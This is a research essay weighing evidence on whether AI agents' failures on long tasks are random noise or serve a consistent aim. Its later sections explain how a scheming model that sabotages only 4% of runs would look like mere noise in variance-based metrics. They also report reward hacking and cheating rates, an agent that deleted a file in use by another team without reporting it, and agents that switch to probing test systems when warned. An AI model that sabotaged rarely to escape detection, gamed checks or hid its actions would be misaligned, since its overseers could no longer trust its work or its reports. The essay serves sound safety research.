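If the walker can see the line and corrects only a tenth of the deviation at each step, the variance levels off at about 5.3, however long the walk. The typical deviation is about 2.3 cm.

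Now suppose the blindfolded walker also drifts 0.1 cm to the left with every step. This drift is bias, and it never cancels.

| Steps without correction | Squared bias | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% |

Drift starts out much smaller than noise but eventually outgrows it if neither is corrected. Correcting a tenth of the deviation at each step would limit the drift to 1 cm, and variance would then make up 84% of the error.

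Hägele and colleagues argue that variance typically accumulates over a run unless something corrects it, and that correction is often impossible in the real world because actions can't be undone. They are right about the variance, but their finding is about its share of the error. For that share to grow with the length of the run, models must have little systematic drift or be good at correcting it. The researchers' experiment with very small models is the best evidence that models might meet this condition.

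### Models trained to imitate an optimizer

The experiment asks whether a model learns to be an optimizer faster or slower than it learns the right thing to optimize. Hägele and colleagues chose a problem with a known best answer, finding the lowest point of the function

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

Here x is a position given by four numbers, b is the lowest point, and the matrix A sets how steeply the surface rises in each direction. With two numbers instead of four, the surface would be a bowl. The researchers made the surface curve 50 times as strongly in one direction as in another, so it resembles a long, narrow valley.

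A conventional program served as the teacher. It used steepest descent, always taking a step of length 0.005 in the direction in which the surface fell fastest. The researchers ran it for 4,096 steps from each of 20,000 random starting points, which produced about 80 million examples of a position paired with the teacher's next step. They wrote the numbers out as digits and signs, and trained transformers (the type of network behind language models) to predict the digits of the step one at a time, much as a chatbot predicts words.

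The training data contained only positions on the teacher's own paths. In the test, each model took 2,048 steps, each starting where the last one ended. Its input included its current position but not how it had got there. A poor step could therefore take it to a region where the training data had few examples.

Larger models predicted the teacher's steps better, with the improvement following a smooth power law. They also followed the correct path for longer when working from their own predictions. But error incoherence rose over successive steps at every model size. It leveled off at a lower value in the smaller models because they eventually lost the path and stalled, which limited how far their results could spread. As size increased, bias fell much faster than variance.

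### Learning the goal first

Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. If language models develop in the same way, this could explain both their more consistent preferences and their less consistent failures. A larger model would represent more clearly which outcomes are better, and a forced choice between two outcomes requires little more than that. On a long task, it would pursue the right objective but not always achieve it. As models grew, their systematic errors would disappear first, and the remaining failures would mostly vary from one attempt to the next.

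The experiment supports this account less than it seems to. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, attributed the small models' bias to a lack of ability, and the details support this. Every model trained on paths to the same lowest point, so none had a rival goal to learn. The small models were biased because they stalled on the way. Bias fell because larger models got closer to the lowest point, which is part of pursuing the goal reliably. To separate learning a goal from pursuing it reliably, researchers could train models on paths to two different low points and see whether larger models settled on one before they could reach it.

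The variance in this experiment comes from differences between starting points, and that isn't the kind that would support this view either. If the researchers had repeated the test from a single starting point, as they repeated exam questions, every path would have been the same and error incoherence would have been 0.

Another problem is that the teacher program can't stop at the lowest point, because every step it takes is 0.005 long. Instead, it steps back and forth across that point. If 2,048 steps are enough to get there, runs from different starting points will finish scattered around the lowest point, with an average very close to it. Even a perfect imitator's error would then be almost all variance. That error may be tiny compared with these models' errors, but it means that error incoherence had to approach 1 as the imitation became perfect.

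The experiment still shows that training on a single goal can reduce bias faster than variance. It provides much weaker evidence about whether a language model that ranks outcomes consistently has learned a goal but pursues it unsteadily.

### Long chains of easy steps

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tests compounding more directly, with a task that requires almost no planning or knowledge. The researchers gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The main tests used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without reasoning first.

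All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3 32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the share of runs without a mistake would have taken 69 turns to fall to half. Falling to half by turn 15 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn. Larger models lasted longer, and the gains showed no sign of shrinking with size. This supports the idea that a test of single steps can miss large differences in long runs.

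It also shows that the simple formula is too optimistic, because accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced each model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen proportion of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower when the history contained more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a language model learns to continue a text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a text full of mistakes contains more mistakes.

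Even models with more than 200 billion parameters got worse when the history contained errors, although they were almost perfect at turn 100 when it contained none.

Self-conditioning would make runs differ more than independent errors would, because an early chance mistake would raise the error rate for the rest of the run. Suppose a model errs on 1% of turns until its first mistake and on 10% afterward. Over 100 turns, about 37% of its runs would contain no errors, while a run with its first error at turn 10 would contain about nine more.

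This is the most concrete mechanism anyone has proposed for how a model could be consistent in single choices but not over long runs. But the effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. In the error study, though, failures became less consistent as runs got longer, even in reasoning models, including Qwen3.

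Self-conditioning may still occur in some of those runs. The Qwen3 models in the running-total test could not see their reasoning from earlier turns, so the test doesn't rule out the effect within one long stretch of reasoning. Hägele and colleagues cite research by Feng and others in which failed lines of reasoning biased the steps that followed, and removing them improved accuracy. They infer that models are currently very ineffective at correcting their own errors. In the SWE-bench runs, Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned only before its first action, so for most of each run it worked much like a model without reasoning.

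Larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced error incoherence in most models, which fits the idea that correction limits noise. Reasoning has a much bigger effect on how many steps a model can complete. In a single-turn version of the running-total task, models received many words at once, and the score was the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, could not handle more than six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432 and GPT-5 handled 2,176.

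If any single error makes the total wrong, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps. Those models date from 2025, and reasoning also made most models' choices more orderly on the preference ladders. Part of the apparent difference between single choices and long runs may therefore come from whether the model reasons before answering.

Majority voting over several attempts only slightly increased the length of list that models could add up. If the mistakes had been independent, voting should have removed many of them. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that some failures on long, simple tasks recur across attempts.

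### Time horizons

The nonprofit METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR runs each one six times. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them, and agents usually finish faster than people do.

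GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long they would take people.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest evaluations in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, that length has grown more than 17-fold since GPT-5.

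The figures also depend on scoring. In a July 2026 article on METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, eWeek reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

Horizons this long are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the view, in which models can't stay on track through a long task. But they don't show why some runs still fail. METR's results for GPT-5 are more informative. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

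In METR's tests, all six of GPT-5's runs of a task agreed on pass or fail about two thirds of the time. If a constant error rate explained the failures, tasks of the same length would be about equally risky, and at a 50% success rate all six runs would agree only 3% of the time. The observed agreement means that variance can make up at most about 17% of the squared pass-or-fail error on these tasks, however often GPT-5 failed the third of tasks with mixed results. Near the limit of its ability, GPT-5's failures came mostly from tasks it failed on every run. It may have failed them in a different way each time, which a pass-or-fail score would not show.

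The rate at which success declines with length points the same way. With a constant error rate, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5 as 25 minutes, which makes the 50% horizon 5.5 times as long. METR (2026) describes the decline with the formula

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and a larger β means a sharper fall in success as tasks get longer. GPT-5's figures give a β of about 0.8, while a constant error rate would need about 1.2 to produce the same pair of success rates. A gentler decline is what one would expect if tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty.

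How long a task takes humans is also a poor guide to its difficulty for AI over part of the range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for the models barely changed with length. If errors accumulated with every minute of work, a 30-minute task should be much harder than a 2-minute one. But human minutes are not the same as an agent's steps, so this result counts against only the simplest form of compounding.

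The November evaluations included work whose quality is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits the idea that noise grows when nothing corrects it. An agent can use a failing test to find a bug, but it has no such signal when its research plan is dull. The models may also be worse at this kind of work regardless of how many steps it takes.

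### Repeating the same job

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents get the same result when they repeat a task. It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on tasks from two benchmarks, and ran each task five times. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the study used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that an earlier review had found free of errors.

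They scored outcome consistency as

(2q − 1)²

where q is a model's success rate on a task, and averaged this over tasks. A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The score equals 1 − 4q(1 − q), so it falls as the variance rises. Unlike error incoherence, it measures the amount of variance rather than its share of the error.

Outcome consistency was low for every model, including the newest. Over 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. The models often chose similar kinds of actions from run to run but carried them out in a different order. The researchers conclude that agents need steadier planning and execution as well as better choice of actions. This is close to the claim that models are consistent in single choices and inconsistent over long runs.

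The result is more striking because they turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' word choices wherever they could. The remaining differences came from sources such as hardware rounding and server load, though live web pages and simulated customers may have varied too. Differences far too small to matter in a single step seem to have changed how some runs ended.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their runs vary more. But consistent failure also raises the consistency score. A small model that solves a task 10% of the time scores 0.64, while a larger one that solves it half the time scores 0. Some of the smaller models' advantage may therefore come from tasks they almost never solve.

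Accuracy can't explain everything. A model that solved most tasks every time would score close to 1, and the newest models had not reached that point. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

### Do longer horizons refute the view?

Growing horizons show that long runs don't have to fail after a few hundred steps, but not that runs can continue indefinitely, because any error rate above zero produces a limit. Suppose a model makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them. The repairs cut its rate of lasting errors to 0.1% and lengthen its 50% horizon from about 69 steps to about 690, but its success rate still declines as runs get longer.

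So far, the limit on how long a task models can complete seems to be moving rather than disappearing. METR finds that the task lengths at which models succeed 50% and 80% of the time have grown at very similar rates, which suggests that the whole curve is shifting toward longer tasks. If models had become able to recover from nearly any mistake, success would level off as tasks got longer, and doubling a task's length would barely increase the risk of failure.

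As models become able to complete longer jobs, they also become more consistent on jobs of a fixed length. If lasting errors occurred at a constant rate per hour of human work, a model with a 40-hour horizon would complete about 96% of the tasks that GPT-5 completed half the time. But this gain may not carry over to every kind of job. Rabanser and colleagues tested improving models on the same tasks, and repeated runs still often ended differently.

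## The view that stated preferences do not govern action

A model could rank outcomes consistently and still fail at tasks in varied ways if the ranking didn't affect how it did the tasks. Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report when nothing depends on the answer, and revealed preferences, which are inferred from choices people have to live with. A shopper may sincerely say that buying local food matters most and then buy the cheapest tomatoes every week. If language models resemble this shopper, the rankings in the preference study can be real and stable without helping anyone predict how a software repair will go.

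The experiments support a narrower version of this view. Preferences often predict what a model picks, but there is much less evidence that they affect how well it then performs.

### Rewards for good work

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman offered seven models rewards that the models had ranked. The rewards were the policies and numbers of lives saved described earlier, and the fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices among them. Some of the rankings were troubling. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, notes that the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa far more than people from Western Europe, which would matter a great deal if it affected the models' work.

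Zhou and Ackerman had each model enter a writing competition with an essay, an abstract for a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure, or an English translation of a Chinese passage. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. They ran each task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and once with one from the bottom third. For example, winning might save 60 humans in one version and one cockroach in the other.

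Three other models then judged each pair of entries in both orders, without seeing the rewards, and could declare a tie. Among pairs with a winner, the entry written for the higher-ranked reward won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for entries written for the higher-ranked reward.

The table shows this result beside the other comparisons in the experiment.

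| Difference between the two prompts | Side counted | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked reward | High-ranked | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| High-ranked reward or funding for a children's hospital | High-ranked | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| With or without an appeal for effort | With appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
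| Harmful cause or no cause | Harmful | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The judges declared a tie in 54% of the 8,400 pairs in the main comparison. Counting each tie as half a win would lower the 51.2% to roughly 50.6%.

### Why the appeal for effort matters

On its own, the main result could mean that the judges couldn't tell good entries from mediocre ones, or that the models were already writing as well as they could. The appeal for effort tests both explanations. Winning would fund healthcare at a children's hospital in both versions of the prompt, but one version ended with a plea stressing how important the competition was and how well the model had to do. Entries written after the plea won 76.8% of the time, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect the improvement.

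The control is weaker for translation, where the plea won only 61.8% of the time, compared with more than 80% on each of the other tasks. The finding that rewards did not improve translations is therefore less informative.

Reports on technical failures were also about 66 words longer after the plea, but less than two words longer for a high-ranked reward.

However, a plea for effort is close to an instruction, and companies train models to follow instructions. The control shows that the quality of the writing can change, but not that a desire for some outcome could change it. The comparison with harmful causes comes closer to showing that, because the models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, even though nobody asked them to write badly. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that companies had probably trained the models to avoid, and they excluded outright refusals.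 The effect may be a mild form of refusal, but it shows that models process the consequences of winning and that some consequences affect their work.

The harmful causes had an effect even though they appeared in the same kind of prompt, which told models to focus solely on the topic and not to mention the competition. This also helps answer the objection that models might have ignored the reward because they were obeying those instructions.

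A larger utility gap between the two rewards did not reliably lead to a larger gap in essay quality. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference either. In a smaller check on a programming benchmark, models solved 57.7% of problems for high-ranked rewards, 59.5% for low-ranked rewards and 57.3% for no reward.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preference tests are not finding desires that motivate models in the way similar preferences might motivate an animal. But a model could care about an outcome without letting it affect its writing, just as a conscientious translator has favorite clients but gives them all the same standard of work. The experiment can't distinguish such a model from one with no desires. The distinction hardly matters for predicting how a task will go, because the preference ranking is uninformative either way.

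### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of behavior in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They had five unnamed leading models choose between every pair of 72 entities that could receive donations. They also asked each model to rank 36 of the entities directly. These rankings closely matched those derived from the pairwise choices, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order.

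In separate conversations, the researchers asked which of two entities a user should donate to. The models recommended the ones they preferred, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This is weaker evidence than the correlations suggest, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. The researchers also acknowledged in the prompt that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

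The refusals are more informative. Models often declined to give donation advice, so the researchers repeated each request up to 100 times and counted the attempts. All five models refused more often when the request involved entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. When refusing requests about the entities they ranked highest, three of the models almost always called the donation a personal decision, but they gave more varied reasons for the entities they ranked lowest.

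Slama and colleagues tested the models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and told them that correct answers would help a user win money for one of the entities. Two models were more accurate when the money would go to an entity they preferred, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. For the first two models, the rank correlations between preference and accuracy were substantial, at 0.55 and 0.64, but a rank correlation reflects the order of the scores rather than the distance between them. Slama and colleagues reported accuracy differences of less than one percentage point.

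They found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, drawn from GAIA and from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. These tasks resemble the error study's software repairs more than the writing competition does.

These results rule out the strongest form of the view, that a model's preference ranking predicts only its answers to more questions about preferences, because a refusal changes what a user gets. But when a model agreed to help, it did about equally good work whoever benefited. All five models answered with as little reasoning as their settings allowed, so the results are weaker evidence about models that deliberate first.

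### Diagnoses and games

A model's decisions can also follow a consistent set of preferences that differs from the one it reports. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied this in medical diagnosis. Given a patient's details, a model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked for the probability p that the patient was ill. A model that minimizes expected cost would compare

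Diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Rule out: p × cost of a missed illness

Defer: cost of deferring

Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 1, deferring carries a loss of 0.5, and the patient has a 10% chance of being ill. If a model's stated loss for a missed illness is 20, it should defer, because ruling the illness out has an expected loss of 2. If it rules the illness out anyway, its choice implies a loss of less than 5 for a missed illness.

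In this way, the researchers inferred from many decisions the costs that best explained them, and compared these with the costs the models reported. They tested GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. The models' reported costs matched 24% to 60% of their decisions, while the inferred costs matched 61% to 82%. All of the models exaggerated how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm.

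The gap differed greatly between models. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the reported costs matched at most 28% of decisions and the inferred costs matched 82%. When Llama 4 Scout reported its costs for a specific case, those costs matched 60% of decisions and the inferred costs matched 61%.

The comparison is biased toward the inferred costs, since the researchers fitted them to the same decisions they were trying to match. In some conditions the models also deferred almost every time, which is easy to match and does not suggest a sophisticated goal. Still, the results make it hard to argue that the decisions were unsystematic. They count against treating a model's description of its priorities as a guide to its decisions.

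The preference study inferred utilities from choices, much as Yamin and colleagues did, instead of asking models to describe them, so its rankings may be better guides to action than the self-reported costs. But the diagnostic choices also changed with the framing. Adding a probability of illness to the prompt, even the model's own estimate, made the models defer less and substantially changed their implied costs. Telling a model which costs to use usually moved its decisions in the right direction, although the decisions of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning moved the wrong way in a quarter of the settings.

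*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compares the choices three open models made in short preference tests with those they made in games. The models took 15 tests, mostly adapted from behavioral economics, such as dividing money with another person. They also played three games in which their own payoff, a partner's payoff and the environment could conflict. The games lasted up to five rounds, and the researchers told the model what rule its partner would follow.

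In one game, each player decides how much to put into a common fund. Suppose each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to the player and 0.8 to the partner. The researchers described a model's altruism with a number a between 0 and 1, so that the value it places on money is

(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff

For a model with an altruism of 0.5, keeping a token is worth 0.5 and contributing it is worth 0.6, so the model contributes it. If altruism is 0, keeping the token is worth 1 and contributing it is worth 0.4, so the model keeps it.

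All three models had an altruism of about 0.5 in the short tests but close to 0 in every game. They also gave the environment much more weight in the tests than in the games, and almost none in a game about sharing a limited resource.

Differences in planning can't easily explain why the models earned more for themselves than their test answers predicted. They did so even in the last round of a game, when there is nothing left to plan for.

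Parameters fitted to one game helped predict the models' choices in the others, so their play was not arbitrary either. When Abels and colleagues told the models what to prioritize, the priorities inferred from their play correlated with the instructions at 0.87 to 0.92. In one of the exceptions, models told to care only about the environment gave it an average weight of only 0.42 in the resource game, compared with 0.99 in a game about preventing a shared loss.

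This is strong evidence that a preference measured in one setting may not carry over to another. It is weaker evidence about action, because the tokens in the games were as hypothetical as the money in the tests. A model may also assume that the point of a game is to win. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) argue that the gap between stated and revealed preferences depends on how researchers ask, and they criticize the field's heavy reliance on forced choices between two options. If a model is nearly indifferent between the two options, there is no reason to expect its choice to carry over to other settings.

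### Having to do the chosen task

The strongest evidence that models act on their preferences comes from *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026). Twenty models from ten providers chose between two tasks and then had to do the one they picked. This is a much harder test than the open questions in the preference study, where models named a top-ranked outcome but their answers had no consequences.

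In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the 200 questions were real ones from Quora. Cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. In another experiment, the models chose between professional tasks from 44 occupations. More capable models had stronger preferences there too, but the evidence on cycles was less clear.

Position bias complicates these results. On the professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favored the first option by odds of about 257 to 1. Because the researchers randomized the order, a model that mostly picks the first task can easily produce cycles. When they excluded models with a strong position bias, the correlation on questions weakened slightly, to −0.60. On professional tasks it was only −0.25 and not statistically significant.

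The researchers prefer the results for all the models because they consider a choice driven by position incoherent, whatever its cause. Including all the models is reasonable for predicting what a model will choose, but less useful for finding out whether larger models have more consistent preferences about the work itself, since always picking the first task doesn't show a preference for either task.

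But the weaker correlation doesn't rule out a trend. With only 13 models left, a correlation of −0.25 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.35. Five of the seven excluded models were also among the eight least capable, so the exclusion narrowed the range of capability, which tends to weaken a correlation.

When other features were the same, the models avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear by odds of about six to one. They also tended to avoid tedious work. When offered a short or a long version of the same job, they were more likely to choose the short one for sorting words or converting temperatures than for writing metaphors or crossword clues, even when both kinds of job involved the same amount of text. More capable models avoided tedious work more strongly.

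*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from the activations of two open models. The researchers trained probes on these activations to predict which of two tasks a model would choose, and found a pattern that tracked the model's preferences as they shifted across prompts and situations. This makes it less likely that such choices are only a habit of replying with a particular letter.

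These results count against the claim that models' preferences exist only in answers to hypothetical questions. However, *AI Revealed Preferences* did not test whether the same models' stated rankings predicted their choices, or whether the models did better on the tasks they chose. The researchers cut off the professional tasks after 300 tokens (a few paragraphs of text) without telling the models, so although the choice had a consequence, there was little finished work to assess.

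### Selecting a task and sustaining effort

Someone who prefers gardening to bookkeeping will garden on every free afternoon. When the tax return is due, the same person may do the books as carefully as ever. The preference affects which task the person chooses, but not how much effort they put into a task once they have started it.

Most of the evidence fits a distinction between what models choose to do and how well they do it. Models' preferences predicted which tasks they took, which donations they recommended and which requests they refused. These preferences had little or no effect on the quality of an essay, the accuracy of an answer or the success of a long task.

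A model's preferences can influence its choice even when the user has asked for a random one. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's picks correlated at about 0.8 with how much it said it liked each activity. Giving the model a tool that flipped a coin removed the bias.

They also asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user had promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models shifted their estimates toward the side that benefited the good cause. The reward had no effect in the writing competition, but the situations differ. Here the model could secure the donation by picking a suitable number, whereas in the competition it could only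 improve its chances by writing better.

Another experiment by Betley and colleagues is the best evidence that preferences can sustain effort. They told models to send bitcoin to a recipient, using a tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. All the models persisted longer for some recipients than for others. When Gemini 3.1 Pro could choose the recipient, 68% of its runs were still going when the researchers stopped them after 300 turns. By then it had tried about 149 times.

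The researchers describe this experiment as exploratory. They removed refusals, but a model with doubts about a recipient might agree to help and then give up early out of caution, which would look the same as a lack of enthusiasm. Persistence is also not always good work, as when a model tries a broken tool 149 times.

The experiment suggests why the distinction may be harder to draw on long tasks. Each error message gave the model another choice between retrying and stopping. A short essay involves few such choices, but a software repair involves many, including which file to read, whether to run another test and when to finish. A preference that affects only choices could affect each of these, so a model that dislikes tedium might skip dull checks. The null result from Slama and colleagues on tasks with tools counts against a large effect, but they varied who would benefit from the work,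 not how tedious it was.

If preferences have little influence once a model starts a task, consistent rankings don't conflict with inconsistent failures. But this view doesn't explain why the failures vary. In the error study, a stable preference would have been the same on every attempt at a task, so it would have made the failures more alike. For example, a model that disliked running tests would tend to skip them each time.

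## Whether failures on long tasks serve a consistent aim

Failures that differ from run to run can still serve the same aim. A burglar who tries the front door on Monday, a window on Tuesday and the cellar on Wednesday is trying to get in each time. If agents on long tasks fail like this, a model could have a consistent aim even though its failures vary.

The explanations differ most on whether failures on long tasks serve a consistent aim. If most failures come from small errors that pile up over a long run, they have no aim, and better error correction should remove them. If the failures do serve an aim, better error correction might only help the agent achieve it.

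### Two sources of bias

Hägele and colleagues split bias into two parts:

Bias = Bias(mesa) + Bias(spec)

Bias(mesa) is how far a model's average behavior departs from what its training rewarded. Bias(spec) is how far what the training rewarded departs from what the developers intended. Suppose a company wants a support agent to solve customers' problems but rewards it for closing tickets. An agent that promptly closes every ticket without solving anything has only bias(spec). An agent that regularly leaves tickets open by mistake also has bias(mesa).

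Hägele and colleagues believe the objectives in their tasks matched what was intended. They worry that where objectives don't match, Bias(spec) would come to make up most of the error, because greater capability reduces variance and Bias(mesa) but doesn't correct a bad objective.

For example, suppose a training objective misses the developers' intention by 1, and a model misses the objective by another 3 in the same direction, with a variance of 16. The total bias is 4, so squared bias is 16, equal to the variance, and variance makes up half the error. A more capable model might miss the objective by only 0.3, with a variance of 0.16. Its total bias is 1.3, so squared bias is 1.69, and variance makes up about 9% of the error. In this case, failures would become more uniform as models improved.

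The error study defined success on its software repairs as passing the unit tests, so it could not have detected this kind of failure there. A repair that passed the tests without fixing the bug would have added neither bias nor variance.

### A purposeful failure in 4% of runs

Suppose an agent sabotages its task in 4% of runs, deliberately and in the same way each time. If a sabotaged run scores 1 and any other run scores 0, the average squared error is 0.04. Squared bias accounts for only 0.0016 (0.04²) of that, so variance makes up the other 96%.

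An agent that ruined 4% of its runs through random slips would get the same 96%.

Recording how each run failed hardly helps. Suppose the scoring treats ten kinds of sabotage as separate outcomes. An agent whose sabotage is always of the same kind still has a variance share of 96%, and one that spreads its sabotage evenly over all ten has a share of 97.8%. When failures are rare, nearly all the variance comes from the difference between succeeding and failing, so the share barely depends on whether the failures resemble one another.

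Acting rarely can also be part of a plan. A good poker player's bluffs are all meant to win money, but the player bluffs only some of the time and unpredictably, because opponents would learn to exploit a regular pattern.

Sohl-Dickstein's view that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias is correct if the schemer sabotages most runs. If it sabotaged 90% of them, variance would make up only 10% of the error. But if it waited for a good opportunity and found one in 4% of runs, the error would be almost all variance, as it would be for a model that was merely unreliable.

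A high variance share therefore cannot show that failures are aimless, so Hägele and colleagues go too far when they conclude from it that advanced systems' failures on complex tasks probably won't reflect any stable goal. This doesn't mean the failures they measured were purposeful. When a model gives a different wrong answer to the same physics question on each attempt, confusion is a much better explanation than a hidden plan.

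To tell whether failures on long tasks serve a consistent aim, researchers have to look at what the failed runs have in common. Studies of reward hacking do this by examining whether an agent that failed to do a job properly was trying to appear to have succeeded.

### How often agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

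The 4% in the calculation is therefore a realistic rate for a leading model. But an average over scenarios does not show whether a model cheats consistently in the same scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon's rate would be 8.0% if it cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario, and variance would then make up 92% of the error. The rate would also be 8.0% if it cheated in every run of two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, and there would then be no variance.

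Results from a smaller benchmark suggest that one model's cheating is concentrated in particular situations. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a cheating rate of about 10% for Fable 5.2, with substantial cheating in only two environments and almost none in the rest, but describes these results as very tentative.

The cheating does point in one direction, since reward hacking makes the task look finished. For example, Faisal describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. However, the tests count only such cheating, so they can't show that agents' failures in general lean toward a higher score.

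Cheating is also common outside Gray Swan's tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated, with GPT-5.4 doing so at a rate of 14.1%.

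### Whether the cheating is deliberate

If cheating serves an aim, agents should cheat more when it is useful and look for another method when one is blocked. There is some evidence of both.

*Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking* studied GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro playing chess and tic-tac-toe against a computer. The models cheated less when they had a viable alternative. We would expect this from an agent weighing its options, and random slips would not produce it. The researchers call their findings preliminary.

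Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three prompts. One didn't mention cheating, one told the models to solve the exercise legitimately, and the strictest listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Without a warning, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. The overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating. The methods also shifted from searching the web for published solutions toward probing the systems that ran the test.

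The shift in methods looks like models replacing web searches with probing, but it could also occur without any model switching, if the warnings discouraged web searches more than probing. The experiment also can't show whether a given failure repeats, because it ran each combination of model, exercise and prompt only once, for a total of 1,518 runs.

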